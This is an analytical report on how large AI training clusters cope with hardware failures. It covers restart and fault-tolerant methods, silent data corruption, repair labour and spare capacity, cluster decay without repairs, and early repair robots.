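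To rejoin, the failed group needs a copy of the current parameters, but the other groups keep changing them. While the healthy groups compute step 100, for example, the returning group copies the parameters from the end of step 99 from the healthy servers. It has done no training in this step, so it contributes zeros to the pooled result. It then receives the same total as every other group and applies it to the same starting parameters. All 12 groups therefore finish step 100 with identical copies of the model, and the returning group trains normally from step 101.

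With this method, in every 18 minutes, all 12 groups train for 8 minutes, 11 of them train for another 7, and the whole cluster pauses for 3. The effective training time is (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80%.

The three-minute pause used in the calculation is partly a forecast. In the test, the cluster paused for about three minutes when the group failed and another 100 seconds when it came back. Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of the first pause to a software bug and a feature that smooths out sudden changes in power draw. They expect their fixes to remove those 90 seconds but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured pauses, the same calculation gives about 72%.

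The next table shows how effective training time at 100,000 GPUs changes with the failure rate. It includes failures every 30 minutes, which follows from Epoch AI's failure rate, and every 50 minutes, which follows from the rate on Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

| Time between failures | Whole cluster restarts (10 minutes) | Fault-tolerant, 3-minute pause | Fault-tolerant, pauses as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
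| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% | 90% |

If failures came only every 50 minutes, the old method would do as well as the new one is supposed to do at 18.

Dropping and re-adding groups changes how much data the model sees in each step, which could make the model worse. To check, Salpekar and colleagues trained small models on 256 GPUs while repeatedly stopping groups, in some runs three at a time. Training became more erratic for a while, but the finished models were about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. They could run only one short test at full scale. Google has reported, without giving details, that its system for training Gemini also continues with fewer chips after a local failure.

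### Do failures limit the size of a run?

Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not limit the scale of training. It calculates that a cluster training a model the size of Llama 3 would need about 70 million GPUs for a new failure to occur in the time it takes to save one checkpoint. Storing checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs would raise that number to about 560 million. For the larger models that such clusters would train, Epoch AI finds no practical limit.

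Restart time sets a much lower ceiling on cluster size. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a cluster of 300,000 GPUs has a failure every ten minutes, so if each restart took ten minutes, the cluster would make no progress. The largest clusters already have hundreds of thousands of GPUs. If each failure paused training for only three minutes, the ceiling would be about a million GPUs, and training would become very inefficient well below that size.

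So the claim holds only in a weaker form. Failures set no fixed limit on the size of a run, but the time lost to each one has to fall roughly as fast as clusters grow, and that takes continual engineering. Epoch AI anticipated part of this. It describes recovering from copies of the model on other GPUs as one alternative, much as Meta now does, and acknowledges that significant engineering work remains. It also assumes that working spares are always available, which eventually depends on someone repairing or replacing the broken servers.

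### What engineers still do

A few years ago, people did most of this recovery by hand. Meta's engineers had to restart the training of OPT-175B, released in 2022, dozens of times. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs themselves because the software for training language models had no automatic recovery.

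Some teams still restarted interrupted runs by hand in 2025. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models with up to 40 billion parameters, reports that the developers had to submit a new job manually after every interruption. It notes that a cluster's scheduler can queue follow-on jobs in advance, which removes much of this work.

Llama 3 was trained on about 16 times as many GPUs as OPT-175B, yet Meta reported only three significant manual interventions, 0.6% of the run's interruptions. Meta does not define "significant", so the figure may leave out smaller interventions by staff.

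On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, automation handled failing drives, memory errors and operating system crashes with little human help. Numerical errors, including silent data corruption, caused only 5.5% of the interruptions but often needed a person to investigate, sometimes for days.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is hard to trace because the wrong results spread to every other GPU when the GPUs pool their calculations. Wan and colleagues describe a GPU that miscalculated only some of the time, and only with certain types of number. Finding it took more than eight hours of stress tests.

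ByteDance's replay method is meant to automate this search. Suppose one of 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, is corrupting results. The system divides the servers into six groups of four in numerical order and runs a smaller version of the job on each group. If the group with servers 12 to 15 goes wrong, the fault is in one of those four. The system then regroups the servers so that each group contains every sixth one, and runs the test again. If the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong, the faulty server must be 13, the only one in both groups. The method relies on only one server being faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case.

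Meta's engineers check suspect servers by running the same piece of training on each one and comparing the results. This works only after they turn off every feature that makes the results vary slightly from run to run. Any remaining difference points to faulty hardware.

Such faults seem to occur regularly on large runs. Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how faulty GPUs affect training. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused all the numerical errors over what was probably about ten weeks, which suggests a similar rate.

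Tyagi and colleagues studied what happens when nobody catches the fault. They simulated defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 GPU to see what errors the defects produce, then injected those errors into one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Depending on the model and the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a model whose prediction error was within 1% of normal.

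The other runs either crashed or produced a worse model, and the number format strongly affected which happened. For the smaller model, 16.7% of runs in the 16-bit format FP16 crashed, and 11.0% finished with a changed prediction error. In the 8-bit format FP8, 41.9% crashed and only 0.5% finished with a changed error. A crash is better for an operator because it triggers recovery, while a silently damaged model can go on training for weeks.

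Some of the larger models did worse than undamaged models on two language tests, even though their prediction error had recovered or had never visibly changed. The models in this study were thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, and each was trained on 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. In a cluster of thousands of GPUs, the healthy ones would dilute some kinds of error much more.

### AI agents as operators

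AI agents now help monitor training runs. In its November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

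The 79% covers monitoring in general, so it does not measure how well agents diagnose hardware faults. It is also not comparable with the 97.8% that Meta's tool achieved, because that tool is a conventional program that does one narrow job. Long investigations are probably harder for agents. Across all types of research tasks, they completed 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Tracing silent data corruption can take even longer.

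But the rates are rising fast. In March 2026 they were 23% for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% for the longer ones. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

### What the three interventions leave out

Meta's count of three interventions leaves out repairs to the servers that software had removed from the run, and these can take a long time. In *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 72,550 repair tickets that one AI hardware platform generated over four years. They do not name the operator, but three of the four authors work at Meta. On this platform, firmware senses a fault, management software diagnoses it, and scheduling software decides what to do with the server.

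In 49% of the tickets, the fault had spread from one layer to another. The layers can then interfere with each other, for example when two of them apply conflicting remedies to different faults on the same server. Tickets that involved only one layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while those that involved the hardware and all three software layers took 36.5 days. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the longer time to the difficulty of diagnosing such faults, though some of it may have been spent waiting for parts or a technician.

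## What work is left for technicians, and how much of it is there?

After software swaps a spare into a training run, the broken server still has to be diagnosed, repaired and tested. Most of the steps between its removal and its return are tests and decisions. Software now handles most of them, but a few steps still need a person in the building.

### From removal to return

Software normally takes a faulty server out of use. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta research clusters where the scheduler removed a server immediately for a serious fault and after the current job for a milder one. In both cases, the server got no new work until it passed every check.

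Many failed servers need only a reboot. *Story of Two GPUs* reports that clearing a failed server of jobs and rebooting it took an average of 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, on the Delta cluster. If the reboot doesn't help, the server stays out of use until someone replaces the GPU. The 18-minute average does not seem to include that wait.

Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe what happens at Google when a reboot doesn't fix a machine. The machine runs stress tests for many hours. If it fails, an AI model trained on past repairs estimates which of the machine's more than 100 replaceable parts are faulty, and the system tells a technician what to do. For a suspected processor fault, the technician first reseats the processor. The machine then repeats the tests. If it fails again, the technician swaps the processor, then the motherboard. After too many rounds, expert technicians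 take over the diagnosis.

Diagnosis can be difficult because the part that goes missing may not be the faulty one. If two GPUs in a server go missing and both connect to the processor through the same chain of PCIe parts, the chain is more likely to be at fault than the GPUs. Wen and colleagues report that, in cases with several missing GPUs, their system recommended work on the PCIe parts 76% of the time and on the GPUs only 8.5% of the time. A technician who replaced the GPUs first would usually have swapped working parts.

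Google randomly assigned machines to either the model or its previous system, which used many hundreds of hand-written rules. The model cut the average time in the repair loop by 18.3% for servers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and by 16.1% for servers with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The H100 result comes from only 225 repairs and has a standard error of 7.6 points. Software could diagnose 93.9% of the H100 cases without an expert, up from 83.1%, and 82.8% of the TPU cases. Google's experts still have to diagnose about one in 16 H100 cases and one in six TPU cases.

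Google's engineers and technicians used to decide what to try on a broken machine. Software now makes most of those decisions, and technicians carry them out.

NVIDIA offers its customers a similar system. According to the *Mission Control autonomous hardware recovery 28.4 Release Notes*, it runs diagnostics on a failed tray in a GB200 rack, makes the repairs it can and opens a support ticket for the rest. On the Microsoft cluster described in *SIGMA*, software also files the ticket, with the diagnostic data attached. A second automated system, run by Microsoft's cloud division, then takes the machine out of service and starts the repair.

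A technician then reseats or replaces a cable, memory module, drive, power supply, network card or tray of GPUs. Reseating often works because, as Kokolis and colleagues note, poor electrical contact is a common cause of PCIe errors. When a part has failed for good, someone has to remove it, return it to the vendor and fit the replacement.

After a technician replaces a part, software does most of the remaining work. NVIDIA's system updates the new part's firmware, checks its settings and tests it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers several clusters with thousands of GPUs, describes an acceptance test that every repaired server must pass. The test takes 2 to 2.5 hours and stresses the GPUs, the processor and the connections between them. NVIDIA's equivalent test for a whole GB300 rack has a default time limit of four hours.

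Some servers are replaced instead of being returned to service. *Guard* (2026), a paper on finding servers that have slowed down without failing, describes a rule that if a server needed investigating three times in a week, a person marked it for replacement. The person could do this remotely.

### Where the time goes

Wen and colleagues say that machines spend many hours in testing and even longer waiting for a technician. Faster software can't shorten that wait, but a better diagnosis can reduce the number of visits.

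*SIGMA* reports that the average time a cluster was short of a server fell from 116 hours to 12 after Microsoft automated the steps around the repair. These figures don't measure how long the broken machine took to repair, because Microsoft's system moves the work to a healthy machine elsewhere in its cloud and the repair carries on separately.

*SIGMA* also reports that, assuming a replacement is available immediately, detecting the fault and testing the new machine took 55.5 hours in March 2025 and 5 hours in August. Subtracting these from the full turnaround times leaves about 61 hours in March and 7 in August, presumably spent waiting for a machine. The paper identifies the schedule on which outside staff service the chips as the main limit on repair time.

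### Cables, power and coolant

Google's diagnostic model treats each machine separately, so it doesn't cover the network between machines. With one network port per GPU, as in Lablup's cluster, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 100,000 links in the first layer of its network alone. Each link has a connector at each end, often with an optical module, a plug-in part that converts electrical signals to light and back.

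Switches and cables caused only 5.3% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job, according to Salpekar and colleagues, but cabling may take up a far larger share of technicians' time. A Meta worker told WIRED that a robot able to swap cables could remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles, TechRepublic reports. If that is roughly right, some technicians spend most of their day on cables, and much of that work is probably unrelated to stopped training runs. It may include wiring new racks and replacing links that have become unreliable but still work.

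Newer racks bring heavier repair jobs. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for a rack-scale system allow only trained technicians to replace a tray of processors and GPUs or the busbar, the metal bar that carries power through the rack. They don't place that restriction on fitting a blank panel. Lenovo also restricts work on the water loop, the pipework that carries coolant through a tray. NVIDIA has a separate procedure for returning a power shelf, which supplies electricity to the rack, to service after a replacement.

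Cooling caused two of the 678 interruptions on Meta's job. This count is a poor measure of the labour cooling requires, since pumps, fans and pipes need regular maintenance even when they never stop a run. Electricians and plumbers, rather than server technicians, do much of this work, and the amount depends more on the size of the building than on how often its GPUs fail.

New clusters need extra attention too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on an open language model, reports that the developers had to fix badly seated cables in the first weeks of their two clusters, and it describes the hardware vendors' help as indispensable. After that, the two clusters were about equally reliable.

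### Why a slow repair need not slow the run

Because a spare takes the failed server's place, slow repairs matter to a run only when the spares run out.

The number of spares a cluster needs is, on average, the number of servers under repair. That equals the failure rate multiplied by the time until each failed server is back or replaced:

spares = failures per day × days to replace

Epoch AI works through an example of a cluster with a million GPUs in 125,000 servers. At the failure rate it uses, 20 servers fail every hour. If replacing each one takes a day, 20 × 24 = 480 servers are out of service at any time, so the cluster needs 480 spares, or 0.38% of its servers. Epoch AI gives this share as 0.3%.

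Epoch AI adds that the loss stays below 1% even if replacement takes several days. By its own numbers, though, the loss reaches 1% when replacement takes 62.5 hours, or about 2.6 days. At 20 failures an hour, that delay would leave 1,250 servers out, which is 1% of the cluster. A week's delay would still tie up less than 3%.

The 480 is also an average, so a cluster with only 480 spares would run short about half the time. If failures are independent, the number of servers under repair follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 22 here. Adding three standard deviations gives roughly 550 spares, which would almost always be enough.

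Small clusters need proportionally more spare capacity. Lablup's 63 servers had about 0.3 failures a day. If each repair took 5.5 days, the average for the simplest tickets in Kulkarni and colleagues' data, a mean of 1.7 servers would be out at a time. The cluster's three spares, nearly 5% of its servers, would then be too few about 9% of the time. Microsoft kept 3.37% of the capacity of its 2,144-chip cluster in reserve.

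For large clusters, the share of servers needed as spares depends on the failure rate and the repair time, not on the number of GPUs. The next table gives the average share of servers out of use at three failure rates: the rate of hardware interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the rate of all interruptions in the Llama 3 run, and Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs.

| Time to replace a server | 1.8 failures per 1,000 servers a day | 3.8 per 1,000 | 6.4 per 1,000 |
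|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.09% | 0.19% | 0.32% |
| 1 day | 0.18% | 0.38% | 0.64% |
| 5.5 days | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 36.5 days | 6.6% | 14% | 23% |

The bottom row uses the average for the hardest tickets in the same data. Repairs in a real cluster wouldn't all take that long, but the row shows how a minority of very slow repairs could take up more spares than all the quick ones. The table also overstates the problem in one way, because many failures clear with a reboot and need no replacement.

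*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates a training job on 4,096 servers in which failed machines go first to automated repair, which takes two hours on average, and then to a person if necessary. Increasing the average manual repair time from one day to three had no significant effect on how long training took. The time to restart the job after a failure had a much larger effect.

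Pattabiraman and colleagues use hypothetical settings. They describe their failure rates as consistent with Llama 3, but the default values work out to about 17 failures per 1,000 servers a day at the start, over four times the Llama 3 rate. That failure rate is harsh, but the assumption about automation may be generous, since it seems to fix four out of five servers in the default case. If the rest took two days to repair manually, about 35 servers would be out at first, and about 20 once repairs had dealt with the servers that fail repeatedly.

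The paper concludes that 32 extra servers are enough, but the pool of 4,160 servers it recommends has 64 more than the job needs. Both numbers are under 2% of the cluster.

All these calculations assume that servers fail one at a time. A burst pipe or a failed power supply unit could disable a whole rack, which holds 72 GPUs in the newest designs. A faulty batch of parts could disable as many over a few weeks. The spare pool also has to cover such events, and it is hard to estimate how large they might be from the average failure rate.

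### How many technicians a large cluster needs

Published failure rates allow a rough estimate of the labour. Hardware caused about 1.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on Meta's 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 22 a day. If each one took two hours of a technician's time, the total would be about 45 hours a day, or about six eight-hour shifts.

At Meta's higher figure of 80 failures a day, repairs would take 160 hours, or 20 eight-hour shifts. Some of those are probably software failures, which need no technician.

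One person covers perhaps 220 shifts a year after weekends, holidays and sick leave, so covering six shifts a day takes about ten full-time technicians, and covering 20 takes about 33. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a cluster of a million GPUs would have 480 failures a day. Repairing them would take 120 shifts a day, or about 200 people.

Two hours per repair is an assumption, and the real figure could easily be half or double that. Reseating a cable may take a few minutes, while replacing a liquid-cooled tray probably takes much longer and may need two people. A technician may also have to return to the same machine several times in Google's repair loop.

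The number of repairs is also uncertain and may well be lower than the number of interruptions. ByteDance's system removed a server at once in roughly a third of failures. If a third of the 22 daily interruptions led to a repair, the work would come to about two shifts a day. The operator would still need more people than that, because keeping even one technician on site around the clock takes three shifts a day, or five full-time employees.

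The estimate would be higher if it included repairing servers that fail their tests before a job starts, replacing cables before they stop a run, all the work on power and cooling, and installing new racks. On a growing site, installing racks could easily be the largest job.

Demand for repairs is also uneven. Over 11 months, one cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied had between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, on a 30-day average. Some of the swings had little to do with broken parts. A bug in the GPU driver caused one wave of failures, and a new health check caused another by exposing unnoticed faults. Still, a team sized for the average month would fall behind in a bad one, and repairs would take longer just when the cluster most needed its spares.

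The companies probably have better numbers internally. In its *breakfix requirements*, NVIDIA asks data-centre operators to record when each repair ticket opened and closed, which part was involved and what was done. Those records would show how many repairs there were and how long each took, but not how much of that time a technician spent working on the machine.

### What the labour costs

Repair labour costs very little compared with the cluster it keeps running. If, for illustration, an hour of a GPU's time is worth $2, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs produces $4.8 million worth of computing a day. At an assumed $100 an hour for technicians, the 45 hours of repair work cost $4,500, or about 0.09% of that, and 160 hours would cost $16,000, or 0.33%. Technicians would have to cost more than $1,000 an hour for the 45 hours to reach 1%.

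Under the same assumptions, idle machines cost more than the people who fix them. A server with eight GPUs loses $16 of computing per hour out of use, or about $2,100 over 5.5 days, while the two hours of labour to repair it cost $200. With 22 failures a day, the cluster would have about 120 servers waiting at any time and lose some $47,000 a day. An operator could afford to hire several times as many technicians if that cut the wait by even a third. Replacement parts add to the cost of repairs, and a new GPU is presumably far more expensive than the visit to install it.

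Even if technicians cost little, there may not be enough of them. According to TechRepublic, Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. People in those trades build data centres and maintain their power and cooling, so the programmes are weak evidence of a shortage of people who can reseat a GPU. By the estimate above, a 100,000-GPU cluster needs only 10 to 33 people for server repairs, far fewer than Meta wants to train each year.

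## How long would a cluster last if nobody repaired it?

If technicians stopped making repairs, software would still remove broken servers from the training run, but none would return. Spares would replace them at first. A reserve of 3.37% of capacity, the share Microsoft held on its 2,144-chip cluster, would last about seven weeks if 2% of servers failed permanently each month, and about three weeks if 5% did. Once the spares ran out, each failure would shrink the cluster.

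Suppose that a fixed fraction p of the remaining servers fails for good each month. The share left after n months is then

(1 − p)^n

On IBM's Vela cluster, about 2% of servers crashed in an average month and as many as 5% in the worst month, which is a plausible range for p, the fraction of servers lost each month. At 2%, a cluster would have 89% of its servers left after six months and 78% after a year. At 5%, it would have 74% and 54%. A quarter of the servers would be gone after ln 0.75 / ln(1 − p) months, which is about 14 months at 2% and 5.6 months at 5%.

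The 5% case is pessimistic because it assumes every month is as bad as IBM's worst. Some crashed servers would also work again after a reboot, although the main cause of IBM's crashes was a failed GPU board, which requires a new part.

### Checking the range against Meta's data

Hardware problems interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job about 1.8 times a day per 1,000 servers. If each interruption permanently disabled a different server, about 72% of the servers would still be working after 180 days (e^(−0.0018 × 180) ≈ 0.72).

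That is a pessimistic bound on server losses, because many faults clear on a restart and one bad server can interrupt a run many times, as Salpekar and colleagues found on this job.

ByteDance's system immediately removed a server in about a third of failures. If a third of all Meta's interruptions permanently removed a server, 87% of servers would remain after 180 days, close to the result for a 2% monthly loss. This estimate is rough because it applies one company's ratio to another's cluster, but it suggests that the true monthly loss is closer to 2% than to 5%.

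| Assumption | Left after six months | After one year | After two years | Time to lose a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of servers lost a month | 89% | 78% | 62% | 14 months |
| 5% of servers lost a month | 74% | 54% | 29% | 5.6 months |
| Meta's rate, every hardware interruption retires a server | 72% | 52% | 27% | 5.3 months |
| Meta's rate, a third of all interruptions retire a server | 87% | 76% | 57% | 12 months |

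All four rows assume that the failure rate stays constant. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, a study of how to maintain computers in space, uses a more general rate for a part of age t:

h(t) = h₀e^(−t/τ) + h_r + h_w(t/T)^k

Here h₀e^(−t/τ) describes early failures, which become rarer as defective parts fail and leave the cluster, h_r is the steady rate, and the last term grows as parts wear out. A cluster that lost its technicians in its first weeks would therefore shrink faster than the table shows, and one that had run for a year might shrink more slowly for a while. The wear-out term is the hardest to estimate because few GPU clusters have run long enough for wear-out to appear.

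Servers also differ in how likely they are to fail, which slows the loss. If a tenth of them failed at 10% a month and the rest at 1.1%, the average rate would start at 2% but fall as the weaker servers failed. After a year 82% would remain, compared with 78% if every server failed at 2% a month.

### Faults that stop many machines

Servers share switches, power supplies and cooling, so one fault in this equipment can stop dozens or thousands of servers. Technicians normally keep these outages short, but without technicians some would be permanent.

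Faults in shared equipment add to the losses from individual server failures. If each rack has a 1% chance a month of permanently losing power or cooling, the cluster loses an average of another 1% of its servers each month. Larger racks leave this average unchanged but make the actual loss vary much more. A campus of eight equal buildings, each with a 5% chance a year of a lasting fault, would lose only about 0.4% of its servers a month on average, but it would have a one in three chance of losing at least an eighth of them within the year. Individual failures at 2% a month would take more than six months to do the same.

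These chances are made up for illustration, and operators don't seem to publish real ones. Meta's count of interruptions gives totals for network and cooling faults but not how many servers each fault affected. A bad cable may cut off one server, while a dead rack switch cuts off every server in the rack.

In early 2026, winter weather disrupted part of the liquid cooling at a very large site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses servers owned by Oracle. The disruption forced several buildings offline for multiple days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reports that the outage damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, the site's developer.

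It is not clear how much computing stopped. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* reports that two buildings were running AI workloads at the time, so the "several" that went offline probably included some not yet in full use. A similar fault would now put far more computing at risk. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that by November 2026 the site had 824 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about a million NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

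A cooling failure also leaves little time to react. Turyshev calculates that a 25-kilogram computing module drawing 5 kilowatts warms by 0.4°C a second once its coolant stops, so it uses up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute. Software can cut the power in time to save the chips, but it can't fix a leaking pipe.

Many machines can also fail at around the same time without sharing a pipe or cable. Turyshev calls it optimistic to assume that failures are independent, partly because a production batch can share a defect and many machines can run the same firmware. Both reasons apply on the ground, where a company may buy tens of thousands of identical GPUs at once. Those GPUs would also wear out at about the same time.

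### Training on fewer and fewer servers

A cluster with 78% of its servers can't necessarily train at 78% of its old speed, because the remaining servers have to form complete groups. Meta's full-scale test used 12 groups of 1,024 servers, or 12,288 in total. After six months of losing 2% of its remaining servers each month, a cluster that size would have 10,885 left, enough for ten full groups and 645 spares. At 5% a month, it would have eight full groups and about 840 spares.

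Some of the surviving servers might also be left out of groups because they would be in different buildings. Meta keeps each group within one zone or building because data takes much longer to travel between buildings. If each of the four buildings started with three groups and lost 2% of its servers a month, each would have enough servers for 2.7 groups after six months. Keeping groups at their original size would leave two per building, or eight in all. The cluster would lose a third of its groups after losing 11% of its servers.

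Engineers, or AI systems doing their job, could avoid most of this through software work alone, by splitting the model differently and making the groups smaller. The same design also offers some protection against larger outages, because if one building went offline, the groups in the other three could in principle carry on. Salpekar and colleagues stopped only one group at a time in their full-scale test, so the loss of a whole building is untested.

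Running a finished model for users, known as inference, is easier to keep going than training because each copy of the model needs far fewer chips. *ReviveMoE*, by researchers at Huawei, describes software that reconnects the remaining chips after one fails, on the assumption that the failed chip may never return. On an 80-chip system, it cut recovery time from 83.1 seconds to 10.2. The tested model consisted partly of many specialised sections, called experts, and losing one in 32 of them barely reduced its accuracy. The researchers exclude network splits and failures of several servers at once. Still, AI systems doing research would run as inference, so that part of a software-only effort should shrink roughly in proportion to the number of working chips.

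### Leaving broken parts in place

Some operators plan for fewer repairs from the start. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping cloud servers running with broken parts inside them, rather than shutting each server down until a technician has repaired it, which the paper describes as the usual practice. Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* puts the reduction in repairs at 60%.

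Hyrax is for ordinary cloud servers. Providers rent these out in small slices, so they can rent out a little less of a server when a part fails. A training run is normally set up for eight working GPUs in every server. If software could run on seven, a dead GPU would remove an eighth of a server's capacity instead of all of it.

In Meta's data, faults in a GPU's processor, memory or temperature control caused 214 of the 678 interruptions, or about 40% of those due to hardware. If each of these faults disabled only one GPU and every other hardware fault still disabled a whole server, the cluster would lose computing power about 35% more slowly. In the pessimistic case above, 81% of the GPUs would be left after 180 days, instead of 72%. This is a best case, because a failing GPU often brings down its neighbours, as with the failed boards at IBM.

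### Project Natick

Microsoft has run a data centre without repairs. In June 2018 its Project Natick lowered a steel cylinder 12.2 metres long to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 117 feet down. According to Microsoft, the cylinder held 864 standard servers in 12 racks, in dry nitrogen. The project's engineers brought it up in July 2020. They had planned for up to five years without maintenance, with the few servers that failed early staying offline until the whole set was replaced, about every five years.

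Project Natick's underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land, according to Microsoft. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 servers failed under water in 25 months and eight days, against eight of 135 on land. (The 855 is slightly lower than Microsoft's own total, and DCD does not explain why.) The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but with only 14 failures, the ratio of the land rate to the underwater rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 24.

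Microsoft's team thinks the main reasons were the nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and the absence of people who might bump components. DCD also credits the steady temperature. If people were a large part of the problem, a cluster without technicians would have somewhat fewer faults than one with them, and the decay rates above would be a little too high. But Microsoft presented its explanation as an untested hypothesis, and the experiment changed all these conditions at once.

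Natick's servers are a poor guide to GPU servers. The vessel drew 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts a server. At Abilene, computing power equal to one H100's takes about 800 watts, by Epoch AI's figures. Microsoft's servers used reprogrammable chips called FPGAs to speed up some tasks, and its description mentions no GPUs, which cause many of the interruptions in AI training. Even Natick's land servers failed at a rate of only about 0.24% a month, roughly an eighth of the rate at which IBM's GPU servers crashed.

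Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who heads its data centre operations, told DCD that the project had worked, but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Asked about data centres run by robots without people, she said "we're also very cognizant that we need people".

### Data centres in orbit

Designers of data centres in space have to plan for hardware failures before launch. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) sets out a Google proposal to fly its TPU chips on groups of solar-powered satellites. According to the paper, technicians now replace failed TPUs by hand, which is cheap and simple on Earth but impractical in orbit, and the simplest solution is to launch extra chips.

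To have a given number of chips working at the end of a mission, an operator must launch that number divided by the share that survives. If 2% failed each month, as in the first calculation above, 30% would survive for five years, so the operator would have to launch 3.4 times as many as it needed. At 5% a month, it would have to launch about 22 times as many. The plan makes sense only if chips in orbit fail far less often than IBM's servers crashed.

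Google's tests address radiation, not ordinary wear. The researchers put a TPU in a proton beam and found no permanent failure from the accumulated dose up to 15 kilorads, about 20 times what they expect in five years. Irregularities in the chip's memory began at 2 kilorads, still nearly three times the five-year dose. Passing particles also corrupted calculations, about once per 17 rads. At the expected 150 rads a year, each chip would have about nine errors a year, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would have around 100 an hour. The researchers think this rate is probably acceptable for inference but say its effect on training needs further study.

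Turyshev assumes a lower failure rate, 12% a year for a 5-kilowatt computing module. With no repairs, 89% of the modules would still be working after a year and 55% after five. The 12% is a design assumption, not a measurement, and Turyshev thinks the true rate could differ by a factor of two to four. Doubling the 12% gives almost the same result as IBM's 2% a month.

Turyshev compares several options, including an orbital data centre with no outside servicing, where failed hardware stays in place until a new satellite replaces the whole unit. Turyshev considers this acceptable only while failures and upgrades remain few. If chips go out of date after four years, replacing whole units would require launching 12.5 tonnes a year per megawatt of computing, compared with 1.25 tonnes for replacing only the computing modules.

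Turyshev therefore proposes robots that swap standard modules. A one-megawatt cluster would need about 400 swaps a year, of which only about 70 would be for parts that had failed or worn out unexpectedly and the rest would be planned. Tomaswick (2026), in *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*, points out that a one-gigawatt cluster, with a little more power than Abilene has now, would need about 400,000 swaps a year and up to 25 tonnes of parts a day.

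No such service exists yet. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a review of what people would need to live in space, finds that past servicing missions show what is possible with particular access points and connections, not that every spacecraft can be repaired. NASA cancelled OSAM-1, a mission to service a satellite not designed for servicing, after cost, schedule and technical problems.

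### Months without repair, but not years

For a period of software-only research, the total computing a cluster delivers matters as well as the number of servers left at the end. Averaging the decay curve over time gives the share of a fully repaired cluster's output:

| Period without repair | 2% lost a month | 5% lost a month |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 94% | 86% |
| One year | 89% | 75% |
| Two years | 79% | 58% |
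| Three years | 71% | 46% |

A company could therefore go without repairs for some months with measurable but modest losses. Over the eight months of Forethought's toy calculation, the cluster would shrink by 15% if 2% of servers failed each month and by 34% if 5% did, which would slow research. The company could cover the loss by installing extra servers beforehand. Staying at full strength for six months would take 13% more servers at the lower failure rate and 36% more at the higher one.

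Without repair, a cluster that lost 2% of its servers a month would have fewer than half left after three years, and one that lost 5% a month would have only one in six. These figures leave out shared equipment, and the pumps and power systems of a large site probably wouldn't run for three years without a fault that needed a person. An argument that assumes constant hardware for that long has to include repair, whether by people or robots.

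## Can robots do the repairs, and when might they?

Robots already do some of the physical work in data centres, and Meta, Microsoft and others are testing them on repairs. Meta's trials became public in August 2026, when WIRED published interviews with current and former employees.

### Meta's trials

Meta has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics on network cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025, TechRepublic reports. Each has two arms. At Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components. Techstrong IT describes them as four-wheeled robots with six-axis arms. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* reports that engineers are still assessing whether they can trust it.

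After 14 months of testing, the Watney robots were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. TechRepublic also reports that the robots stop work to recharge and that staff have to move some of them between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling that NVIDIA's GB300 racks need, which makes the newest hardware the hardest for them to service.

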